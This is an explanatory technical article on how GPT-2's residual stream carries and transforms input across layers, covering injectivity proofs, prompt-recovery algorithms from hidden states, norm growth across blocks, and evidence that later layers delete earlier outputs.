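# How GPT-2's residual stream carries and transforms its input across layers

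## GPT-2, its residual stream, and what it means for the input to persist

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. It takes in text and gives a score to every possible next token. Tokens can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the report by Radford, Wu and colleagues that introduced the model, describes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a maximum input of 1,024 tokens and a training set of slightly over 8 million web documents. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but its weights are public and have not changed since 2019, and researchers still use it to study how language models work inside. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), for instance, uses the smallest version.

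GPT-2 turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version. Each layer then computes another vector and adds it to the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Because layers add to this total rather than overwrite it, the input vector always remains one term in the sum, but whether the input persists in the senses people usually care about has to be measured.

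### The four sizes

GPT-2 is a stack of blocks, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then processes each position separately. OpenAI trained four versions, which differ in the number of blocks and the width of the vector at each position.

| Usual name | Blocks | Width | Parameters (corrected) | Parameters (2019 report) |
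|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 124 million | 117 million |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 355 million | 345 million |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 774 million | 762 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,558 million | 1,542 million |

The two columns of parameter counts describe the same models. OpenAI acknowledges in its code notes that its original counts were wrong, and its August 2019 follow-up post uses the corrected ones. The old figures still appear in papers such as *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), which gives GPT-2 small's size as 117 million parameters.

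OpenAI's code numbers the blocks from 0, so GPT-2 small has blocks 0 to 11. "The state after block 3" means the residual stream at one position after the fourth block has added both of its outputs.

### One token through GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to study how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word. We will follow the second "John", which is at position 9 if "When" is position 0.

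The model looks up two vectors. One, the token embedding, comes from a table with a row for each of the 50,257 tokens. The other, the position embedding, comes from a table with a row for each of the 1,024 positions. Their sum is the embedding state:

$$x_{\text{emb}} = e_{\text{John}} + p_9$$

The first "John", at position 3, starts from the same token embedding as the second, at position 9, but a different position embedding. Neither starting vector holds anything about Mary, the store or the other John. Attention has to bring in whatever the stream at position 9 later contains about them.

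Now block 0 adds two vectors, and blocks 1 to 11 do the same in turn. With $x_{k}$ for the state after block $k$, and $x_{-1}$ for the embedding state, the update is:

$$\tilde{x}_k = x_{k-1} + a_k, \qquad a_k = \mathrm{Attn}_k(\mathrm{LN}(x_{k-1}))$$

$$x_k = \tilde{x}_k + m_k, \qquad m_k = \mathrm{MLP}_k(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde{x}_k))$$

The first line omits that the attention sublayer also takes in the normalised states of all earlier positions. Its 12 heads work in parallel. Each head assigns the current and earlier positions weights that sum to 1, takes a weighted average of 64-number summaries of those positions, and maps the result back to 768 numbers. The MLP expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768.

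LN stands for layer normalisation. The copy of OpenAI's code on DagsHub, a site that hosts machine-learning projects, computes it as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} \odot g + b$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the 768 numbers in $x$, $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, and $g$ and $b$ are learned vectors that stretch and shift each coordinate (the symbol $\odot$ means coordinate by coordinate). Each sublayer has its own $g$ and $b$. As Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, point out, once the division is done the rest is an affine map, that is, a fixed matrix plus a fixed shift.

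The original Transformer of 2017 normalised the running total after each addition, rescaling it each time. In GPT-2, Radford and colleagues moved this step to the input of each sublayer, so the sublayer receives a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the unnormalised original. They also added one normalisation at the end of the network.

After block 11 the model applies that final normalisation and then the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last state into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. GPT-2 has no separate matrix for this. It reuses the token embedding table, transposed, so the score of a candidate token $v$ is a dot product with that token's own embedding:

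$$\mathrm{logit}(v) = \mathrm{LN}_f(x_{11}) \cdot e_v$$

The scores at the last position of the sentence, after "to", predict "Mary". The stream at position 9 also ends in a prediction, for the word after "John". But attention heads at later positions can read from this stream before it reaches the final layer, so its information about "John" can also affect the output at those positions.

### The unrolled sum

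Substituting each update into the next removes the recursion:

$$x_{11} = e_{\text{John}} + p_9 + \sum_{k=0}^{11} (a_k + m_k)$$

The final state of GPT-2 small is thus a plain sum of 26 vectors: two embeddings and 24 sublayer outputs. The state at any earlier depth is also a sum of this kind, with fewer terms. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) starts its analysis from this decomposition, and *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) adds that the sum's norm grows as terms accumulate. To account for this accumulation, Radford and colleagues scaled down the initial weights of the residual layers by $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of such layers.

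*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the sum to understand the whole model. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) credits the idea to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in 2020. On this view, the stream is a channel through which layers communicate, and it does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" by applying a linear map to the stream and "writes" by adding a vector to it. Because the stream has many dimensions, different layers can write in different directions without disturbing one another, and anything a layer has written stays there unless a later layer removes it.

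Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some layers remove information from the residual stream. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they could detect a direction in the stream and write its negative. Some attention heads attend mostly to their own position and seem to do something similar. There is some reason to expect removal because the stream has limited space. All 36,864 MLP neurons in GPT-2 small write into the same 768 dimensions. However, the paper's worked examples are toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The algebra carries over to GPT-2, but how much GPT-2 deletes has to be measured.

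The final scores, or logits, can also be split into contributions from each term in the sum, because the final normalisation divides every term in a given state by the same number. The token embedding's contribution goes straight to the unembedding, a route Elhage and colleagues call the direct path. This path involves no other token, so it can express at most which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

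In GPT-2 the shared matrix restricts it further. Leaving the normalisation aside, the direct path scores $v$ after $t$ as $e_v \cdot e_t$, which is the same number as the score of $t$ after $v$. It cannot favour "Obama" after "Barack" without equally favouring "Barack" after "Obama". It also tends to favour the token itself, since $e_t \cdot e_t$ is the squared length of the embedding, and text rarely repeats a word immediately. An embedding that reached the end undisturbed would make for a poor prediction. The 24 sublayer outputs have to outweigh it or cancel it. (The same output step works on any intermediate state, which is the basis of the logit lens, a technique for reading such states as words.)

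### Four things "the input persists" can mean

A claim that GPT-2 keeps or loses its input may be about any of these:

- The embedding state remains a term in the sum.
- Some procedure, however elaborate, can recover the input from the later state.
- A linear probe can read the input, or some property of it, from the later state.
- Later blocks use it, so that changing it would change what they compute.

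A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's states while keeping the model's weights fixed. It multiplies the state $x$ by a learned matrix, adds a learned constant to each resulting score, and picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, this means finding a flat boundary between them. If the probe succeeds, the state contains the information in an accessible form, but GPT-2 may not use it, since the probe is not part of the model.

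Another common measurement compares the later state with the starting one directly. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

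These measurements can disagree even in a model with two tokens, two dimensions and two blocks. This example leaves out layer normalisation and position. Token A starts at (3, 0) and token B at (−3, 0). Block 0 adds (0, 4) to A and (0, −4) to B. Block 1 adds (−3, 0) to A and (3, 0) to B.

| | Token A | Token B | Cosine with the token's own start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding state | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 1 |
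| After block 0 | (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | 0.6 |
| After block 1 | (0, 4) | (0, −4) | 0 |

By the last row, the token's identity has moved from the first coordinate to the second. Measured by cosine similarity, nothing of the input is left. A probe that reads only the first coordinate, which worked perfectly at the start, now gets 0 for both tokens, but a new probe trained on the final states separates them without error by the sign of the second coordinate.

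Pass-through is information already in the embedding state that reaches a later state because the addition carries it forward. Transformation is a change the blocks make, either by re-encoding what was there or by adding something from context. After block 0, token A's 3 is pass-through and its 4 is transformation. Both identify the token, so we cannot tell from a probe's success at this point which one it relies on, but after block 1 only the transformation is left.

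In the example, the transformation only re-encodes the token. A case from GPT-2 shows how context can enter. Its tokeniser can split "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". Kamoda and colleagues examined the attention weights of block 0 without running the model on any text, and found that for "iens", the token with the highest token-to-token score in head 7 is "sap". This score is one of six terms in the full attention score, and the others involve position and a bias. If the head attends accordingly and copies information about "sap" to the "iens" position, the stream there after block 0 contains information that was not in its embedding state.

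The toy model also shows that the embedding can remain a term in the sum without being recoverable from the total. For A, the final state is (3, 0) + (0, 4) + (−3, 0), which still includes the starting vector. If block 1 had instead added (−3, −4) to A and (3, 4) to B, both tokens would end at (0, 0), and no procedure could use that final state to tell them apart, even though each sum would still include its starting vector. Separating the terms requires a record of each layer's output, but the later blocks have only the total.

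Recoverable information need not be linearly readable either. Suppose four tokens lie at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying a token's coordinates shows whether they have the same sign, but no straight line separates the first two tokens from the last two. An MLP could compute this property because it is nonlinear, so later blocks may use a property even if a linear probe fails to detect it.

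A successful probe doesn't show that later blocks use the information it finds. If we add a block 2 to the toy model, with weights that pick up only the first coordinate, it receives 0 for every token. A probe can still read the token's identity from the second coordinate, but that identity has no effect on block 2. GPT-2 has an extreme case of this built in. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so if part of the embedding state is the same number added to all 768 coordinates, neither the sublayers nor the unembedding ever receive that part. It can still stay in the stream to the end, where a probe on the raw states could pick it up.

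Wang and colleagues identified three heads in blocks 9 and 10 that are largely responsible for the answer "Mary" in the sentence above. They took the state at a name's position just after the MLP of block 0, passed it through the part of each head's weights that determines what the head copies, and converted the result to scores over the vocabulary. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So these late heads can use a name in the form it has after block 0. Because the test simulated full attention to the name and replaced the state a head would normally receive with an early one, it is better evidence of what the heads can read than of what is still in the stream at block 9.

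The test began after the first MLP rather than at the embedding, which is also telling. When Wang and colleagues disabled MLPs one at a time, the model still did the task well except when they disabled the one in block 0. That would fit with the later heads relying on a re-encoded name rather than the raw embedding, though the experiment does not settle it.

The position at which the model uses information from an input token can also change between layers. García-Carrasco and colleagues had GPT-2 small complete three-letter acronyms, and replaced the residual stream at single positions with the stream from a run on a different word. In the early blocks, the replacement harmed the prediction when it was made at the position of the word's capital letter. From about block 8, it did so at the position from which the model predicts the next letter. By then, the information needed from the input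 token was in another token's stream.

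## Proof and reconstruction: recovering the input text from later layers

If two different prompts gave exactly the same final state in GPT-2, no procedure could tell from that state which prompt the model had received. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this almost never happens in models of GPT-2's type. A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers the map from a whole prompt to the state vector at the last token after the last block.

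Every ten-token prompt ending in "to" has the same embedding state at its last position. If the final state at that position identifies the whole prompt, attention must have brought in information about the earlier tokens. The theorem's guarantee about those tokens therefore concerns information that the layers added to the last position, not information carried through from its embedding.

### Why different prompts get different states

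Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, and write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final state at the last token of $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. The squared distance between the two states is

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The prompts collide when $h(\theta) = 0$. The proof holds the prompts fixed and asks which weights would make them collide.

The proof starts from the fact that all of GPT-2's operations are real-analytic, meaning that near any point each one equals a convergent power series. These operations include the attention weights, layer normalisation (because of the small $\epsilon$ under the square root) and GELU, the smooth nonlinear function in the MLPs. Combining real-analytic functions gives another one, so $h$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper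 has no area.

We can rule out "zero everywhere" by finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, we can set all the blocks to output zero, which leaves only the embeddings, and choose embeddings that differ. If they differ only at some earlier token, we can set one attention head to attend from the last position almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy the information there.

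The proof also relies on random initialisation. Training starts from weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, so the probability that they fall in a set with no volume is zero. There are finitely many prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, and therefore finitely many pairs of prompts, so the union of their collision sets also has no volume.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of the weights landing on a collision set stays at zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step size $\eta$ between 0 and 1, including steps computed on small batches of data. Each step replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss. Such a step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none.

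The theorem allows exceptions, but they have probability zero. For example, if two tokens had identical embeddings, any two prompts that differed only by swapping one for the other would collide.

### Does the theorem cover the released GPT-2?

GPT-2's architecture meets the theorem's conditions, but its training may not. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. OpenAI's 2019 report does not name the optimiser. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to Adam and to every layer separately, but its proof excludes low-precision updates and gradient clipping (capping the size of the gradient), which is common in practice.

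Finite precision is a more basic problem. A computer stores weights on a finite grid, where every set of points has zero volume, so the distinction between sets with and without volume is no longer useful. As von Strauss acknowledges, the guarantee applies to an idealised model with real-valued weights. It also sets no minimum distance between states, so two states could differ by less than the computer can represent.

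We can count bits to check whether every possible prompt can have its own state. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 1,024 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary takes about 16,000 bits. A state of 768 numbers has 24,576 bits at 32-bit precision, which is enough, but only 12,288 at 16-bit precision. So if we store GPT-2 small's states at 16-bit precision, some full-length prompts must share a state, regardless of the theorem about the idealised model. Almost all of those prompts would be random strings of tokens, so we can conclude little from this about ordinary text.

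von Strauss did produce collisions by rounding. In LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, rounding the states to 4 bits made a modest number of prompts collide, mostly in deeper layers, while rounding to 8 bits produced none in his sample. For the released GPT-2 weights, then, the theorem gives a strong reason to expect distinct states, but somebody has to look.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, Python code and a mixed corpus called The Pile, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons at each layer. Because computers round numbers, they counted two states as colliding if all their coordinates agreed to within roughly one part in 100,000. They found no collisions in GPT-2 small, medium or large, or in any of the newer models they tested.

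Random prompts mostly differ greatly from one another, so they also ran a harder test. They took the 10 prompts with the closest last-token states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. Again, no states collided in GPT-2 small. They report more than 343 billion comparisons per model, but that figure fits the much larger vocabulary of Gemma 3, the other model in the test. Ten prompts with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens give about 12.6 billion pairs.

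The distances also grew with depth. In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100 prompts, extended each with 1,000 different single tokens, and measured the smallest distance between the extended versions of the same prompt. Averaged over prompts, it was 1.85 after block 0, 3.92 after block 10 and 4.64 at the last layer. (The last figure may not be comparable with the others. Hugging Face's transformers library, which they used, returns GPT-2's last state after the final normalisation by default.)

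They interpret the trend as deeper blocks making the prompts easier to distinguish. It could equally arise because GPT-2's state vectors get longer as layers add to them. If every state doubled in length, all the distances would double too, but the prompts would be no easier to tell apart. The doubling would not affect the next sublayer either, because layer normalisation rescales its input.

von Strauss measured this in LLaMA-3 and Qwen. The raw distances grew with depth, but after he divided by a typical length for each layer they stayed roughly stable. He also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, but used it to follow the distances over the course of training, where he found no steady drift. The GPT-2 distances above are raw, so they are good evidence against collisions and weak evidence that later layers separate prompts better.

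### SIPIT: recovering the prompt one token at a time

Knowing that a state belongs to only one prompt is not enough to identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers it from the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer.

SIPIT relies on the fact that GPT-2's attention only looks backwards. In the sentence about Mary and John, the state at position 9 depends on the tokens up to the second "John" and on nothing after it. If we already know the first nine tokens, we can try different tokens in the tenth place, run the model each time, and see which one reproduces the observed state. The full procedure is:

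1. Start at the first position, with no known tokens.
2. Put a trial vector where the current token's embedding would go. Run the model up to the chosen layer and compute how far the result is from the observed state.
3. Use the gradient of that distance to move the trial vector to a better place, and pick the untried token whose embedding is closest to it.
4. Run the model with that token. If the result matches the observed state within a small tolerance, accept the token and move to the next position. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the moved vector.

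The gradient only affects the order in which SIPIT tries tokens. In the worst case, SIPIT tries the whole vocabulary at each position. For a 20-token prompt, that means about a million tests, compared with around $10^{94}$ possible prompts of that length. SIPIT still recovers the correct tokens from inexact observed states, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

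On GPT-2 small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 made of random tokens. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt, but took over an hour per prompt. In a further test on GPT-2, SIPIT recovered 150 prompts of 100 tokens each, including 50 made of random tokens.

HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based method, recovered nothing. Its designers built it to find prompts for models that combine images and text, and Nikolaou and colleagues had to replace its objective to use it here, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it does its original job. It does show that one search can fail completely on states from which another recovers every token.

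SIPIT's success is also weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. The theorem is about recovering the whole prompt from the last position, but SIPIT identifies one token at a time from the state at that token's own position, with all earlier tokens already known. It gets "Mary" from the state at "Mary", not from the state at "to". SIPIT also works regardless of how the state identifies the token. In the two-token toy model of the previous section, it would succeed after block 1, even though the starting vector had cancelled out and only the re-encoded identity was left.

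### When the search fails

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower variant of the same attack on GPT-2 small. They also worked from left to right with the last-layer states at every position, but they first optimised the trial vector for up to a fixed number of steps. Only then did they test the nearest real tokens in order, accepting the first that reproduced the observed state. If none did, they accepted the nearest one.

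With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, the search recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. The researchers credit the wider choice of candidates, but the extra steps also helped. With 2,000 candidates, doubling the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 brought recovery to about 84%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the smaller search recovered 73%, the larger one 96% and SIPIT 100%.

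Recovery failed because the algorithm's search had not tried the right token before accepting a wrong one. The wrong token produced a visibly wrong state, and by the end of a prompt the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than in successful recoveries. The states therefore contained enough information to reject the wrong token.

Most errors were on common function words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to these tokens' crowded embeddings, where a small error in the trial vector is enough to rank a neighbouring token above the correct one. That is plausible, but they report counts rather than error rates, and common tokens have more chances to produce errors. They also report that 417 of 542 errors were on tokens that begin with a space, but in GPT-2's vocabulary most words in running text begin with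 one. Failed prompts averaged more than three errors each, and many of these may have followed from an earlier error, since each wrong token corrupts the prefix for the tokens after it.

### Recovering a prompt from one position

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried something closer to what the theorem guarantees. Their algorithm, SODA, receives only the 50,257 logits at the last position. GPT-2 computes these from the final state, so they contain no additional information. SODA has no states for the earlier tokens, so it cannot work from left to right. Instead, it starts with an even mixture of all tokens at every position and uses gradients to adjust the mixtures until they produce the given logits.

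For prompts made of random tokens, the share that SODA recovered exactly from GPT-2 small fell steeply with length:

| Prompt length (tokens) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered exactly (%) | 99.9 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 29.4 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

GPT-2 XL gave almost the same results, with 0.3% at ten tokens. Natural text is easier to recover than random prompts. On a small model trained on children's stories, SODA recovered 79.5% of random prompts of up to ten tokens and 95.7% of story extracts of similar length. The 0.2% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary sentences in GPT-2.

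According to the theorem, a ten-token prompt has a unique final state, just as a one-token prompt does. The drop from 99.9% to 0.2% occurs because longer prompts are harder to find. Skapars and colleagues report no false positives when they had access to the logits, which also suggests that the search missed the right prompt rather than that several prompts fit.

### Why recoverable does not mean readable or used

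The theorem already holds at random initialisation, so even an untrained GPT-2 that outputs gibberish gives every prompt a different final state. We therefore cannot use injectivity to determine what GPT-2 learned to keep during training.

Injectivity doesn't show how layers differ either. An injective map preserves all the Shannon information about its input, however badly it scrambles that input. By that measure, the last-token state contains the whole prompt after both block 0 and block 11. To see any change between them, we have to measure what a limited decoder could extract from each state, which is the idea behind measures of usable information.

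Each GPT-2 sublayer is limited in what it can extract from the stream, because it has only one short computation in which to use it. SIPIT runs the model again for each candidate token, sometimes thousands of times, and compares each result with the stored hidden state. No part of GPT-2 does anything like this when it processes text. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails to find the input, this is not because the information is missing. That seems right, up to the limits of precision, so a failed probe is more useful, because it shows that the information is there in a form the probe cannot read.

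Clearly distinct last-token states may still lead to the same predicted word. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of each. They ran these prompts through Llama, Mistral and Phi models, not GPT-2. The models always predicted "dog" as the next word, yet no two prompts produced the same last-token state at any layer they checked. The states still depended on the Wikipedia passage, even though the models did not need it to choose the next word.

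## Measuring how much each layer adds

How easily a sublayer can distinguish the embedding in the residual stream depends partly on the embedding's size relative to what the blocks have added. This relative size shrinks quickly because the stream's norm grows at almost every block.

### How fast the state grows

In GPT-2 XL, the length of the state grows by about 4.5% per block between layers 5 and 41, according to measurements from 2023 on dozens of prompts. It grows faster in the first few blocks. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the state's coordinates rises from about 2 after block 0 to nearly 16 after block 11. If the coordinates average zero, the length is the standard deviation times $\sqrt{768}$, so it rises from about 55 to about 440. The length therefore grows by roughly 21% per block on average, and the rate increases with depth.

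Suppose a vector is in GPT-2 XL's stream at layer 5 and nothing changes it afterwards. Over the next 36 blocks, the state becomes

$$1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$$

times as long, so the vector's length relative to the state falls to about a fifth of what it was. In GPT-2 small, the same calculation gives about an eighth between block 0 and block 11. The embedding state loses more than this, since the blocks before these starting points have already diluted it.

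The assumption that nothing changes the vector is strong. A later block could write more of the same vector, letting it grow as fast as the state, or write its negative, making it disappear sooner. We can't tell which happens from the total length of the state.

A diluted vector can also remain easy to read. If no later block writes along its direction, a sublayer that reads that direction gets a signal a fifth as strong but with no added interference, and larger reading weights can compensate. Dilution does more harm when later outputs overlap with the vector, because they add interference without strengthening the signal.

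Nikolaou and colleagues found that the distances between different prompts' states in GPT-2 small only about doubled between block 0 and block 10. The states therefore got closer together relative to their length, unless most of the eightfold growth in length happens in the last block.

### Why the state grows

If every block added a vector of the same length at right angles to the rest, the length of the state would grow with the square root of the number of blocks. Between layers 5 and 41, the state would become less than three times as long. For it to become 4.9 times as long, later blocks have to add longer vectors, or vectors that point partly along the existing state.

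Later blocks write longer vectors, even though layer normalisation gives every sublayer an input of roughly the same length. The weights of later blocks may be larger, or the normalised state may still carry some property that makes outputs longer, such as the number of separate features it contains. We can distinguish these explanations by giving each block random inputs, which have no such property. If later blocks still produce longer outputs, the cause is in the weights.

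In GPT-2 XL, the tests mostly point to the weights:

- **Attention.** Each head has a matrix that determines what it copies from one position to another. The overall size of these matrices grows with depth at about the same rate as the real attention outputs.
- **MLPs.** When the MLPs receive normalised random vectors, their outputs between layers 30 and 43 grow at the same rate as their real outputs.

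However, only the growth rates match. Random inputs produce much longer outputs than real states do, about five times as long for attention. In the MLPs, they activate about four times as many neurons. None of the MLP weight matrices grows at 4.5% per block. The share of active neurons rises even with random inputs, and this seems to cause part of the growth. So the growth is built into the later blocks, but it's not fully clear how.

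*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a survey of GPT-2's weights and activations by the AI company Conjecture, reports a similar but weaker pattern. The matrices that write to the stream grow with depth, while those that read from it either stay about the same size or shrink early and then level off. But the writing matrices grow far less in GPT-2 large and XL than in small and medium. This finding and the attention result for XL can both be true. The attention test multiplied the matrices that read and write a head's copied information and included the learned scaling of layer normalisation, so the growth it measured could come from something other than the size of the writing matrices.

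The researchers who ran the tests on XL suggested that training produces this growth because GPT-2 can overshadow old content more easily than delete it. To delete a vector $v$, a sublayer has to write exactly $-v$. But it receives $v$ divided by the standard deviation of the whole state, which varies from token to token. If the deviation is 10, the sublayer has to multiply what it receives by −10. At another token where the deviation is 15, the same weights would remove only two thirds of $v$. GPT-2 can avoid this problem by writing slightly larger new content at every block.

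The tests support the claim that the growth comes from the weights, but they don't check this explanation for it, which its proposers presented as a guess.

### The unusual first position

Within a few blocks of GPT-2 XL, the state at the first position in the text becomes far longer than the states at other positions. It stays that way through most of the network and shrinks after about layer 35. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the jump in GPT-2 medium. The length at the first position rose from about 500 to 3,600, mostly because of attention in layer 3, making it close to ten times the length at other positions.

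This exception fits the overshadowing account. The first position can attend only to itself, so if every text starts with the same marker token, that position's state is the same every time. Later blocks could then learn exactly how much to subtract, and the shrinking near the end of GPT-2 XL suggests that they do.

The long first state is also connected to attention sinks, where many heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. In the original model that Baroni and colleagues tested, the first token received at least 30% of the attention in 55% of heads. This position can distort averages, because a state ten times as long as the others contributes a hundred times as much to any sum of squared lengths. The XL measurements of growth therefore left it out.

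### Why neighbouring states look alike

Growth of 4.5% does not mean that each block adds a vector only 4.5% as long as the state. That is the minimum, and it applies only if the new vector points exactly along the old state. If it is at right angles, Pythagoras gives

$$\sqrt{1 + r^2} = 1.045, \qquad r \approx 0.30$$

so the block has to add a vector 30% as long as the state. In XL, the measured growth was well above what outputs of the observed lengths would produce at right angles. The outputs therefore point partly along the existing state. This is some evidence against the assumption in the dilution calculation, because blocks seem to amplify part of what is already there. It doesn't tell us whether that part includes the embedding.

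In Meta's OPT models, the outputs are more nearly perpendicular to the state. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports a cosine near 0 between the state and a sublayer's update, and near 1 between the state before and after the update is added. The state's direction barely changes because the state is much longer than the update. The first layer is an exception because its update is longer than the state it receives.

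Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked a broader question about neighbouring layers: how well could a single matrix predict the next state from the current one? They collected the states of many tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix $X$, and those at the next layer as the rows of $Y$. After subtracting the mean from each and scaling each matrix to total length 1 (written $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$), they computed

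$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert^2$$

where $A$ can be any square matrix. A score of 1 means that a linear map predicts the next layer's states perfectly. A score of 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average. In all the models they tested, which included several sizes of GPT-2, the scores were close to 1, with 0.99 as the headline figure.

Much of this score comes from the skip connection, the addition that carries the old state forward. Suppose a block added a vector that was completely unpredictable from its input and a tenth as long as the state. The best linear map would simply copy the input, and the score would still be

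$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.99$$

To check for this, Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted each state from the next, leaving only what the block added, and the score dropped considerably. They concluded that the small outputs of individual blocks partly explain the near-perfect scores. The blocks are much less linear than the paper's title suggests.

A high score between neighbouring layers is also weak evidence of a high score between the first and last layers. If each block adds an unpredictable vector one-tenth as long as its input, the score between the first and last layers is about 0.89 after 12 blocks and 0.62 after 48. A high score also doesn't prove that a block passes its input through, because $A$ could rotate the state into entirely new directions and still be linear. Because the score uses squared lengths, the first position can dominate the result unless researchers exclude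 that position.

### Do later layers delete what earlier ones wrote?

Dilution makes an early vector relatively smaller, while deletion removes it from the total. To separate these, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, used what they call the projection ratio. Applied to the embedding state, it is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x_k, x_{\text{emb}}) = \frac{x_k \cdot x_{\text{emb}}}{\lVert x_{\text{emb}} \rVert^2}$$

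The ratio is 1 if the state contains the embedding at full strength, 0 if it contains none of it, and above 1 if later blocks have amplified it. Multiplying it by the relative length of the embedding gives the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x_k, x_{\text{emb}}) = \mathrm{PR}(x_k, x_{\text{emb}}) \times \frac{\lVert x_{\text{emb}} \rVert}{\lVert x_k \rVert}$$

In the two-token example from the first section, token A's cosine with its starting vector falls from 1 to 0.6 after block 0, but its projection ratio stays at 1 because the block has made the state longer without removing any of the starting vector. After block 1, the ratio is 0 because that block has cancelled the starting vector. A low cosine alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

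Janiak and colleagues studied the outputs of individual components in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a design similar to GPT-2's. They didn't apply the ratio to the embedding or to GPT-2 itself. In GELU-4L, they found a clear case of deletion. One attention head in layer 0 writes a vector that stays at nearly full strength through layer 1. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 then write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91% of it (the median over the tokens tested).

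To check that these heads were responding to the vector, the researchers subtracted it from the input that determines what the six heads copy. The heads mostly stopped writing against it, and the ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. So a model with layer normalisation can delete most of an earlier output, even though the scale is hard to know. However, the study covers only one head in one small model.

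Deletion also makes it risky to interpret the terms of the unrolled sum separately. In the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the output of the layer 0 head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". This effect appeared just as strong when the head's input came from unrelated text, so the head was not using the sentence to predict "bottom". The layer 2 heads cancelled most of its apparent contribution.

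In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 and larger models. They computed the cosine similarity between the vectors that two adjacent layers add, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families it was around −0.2, so each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added. This reversal was absent at the start of training and grew as training went on. They found no such reversal in GPT-2.

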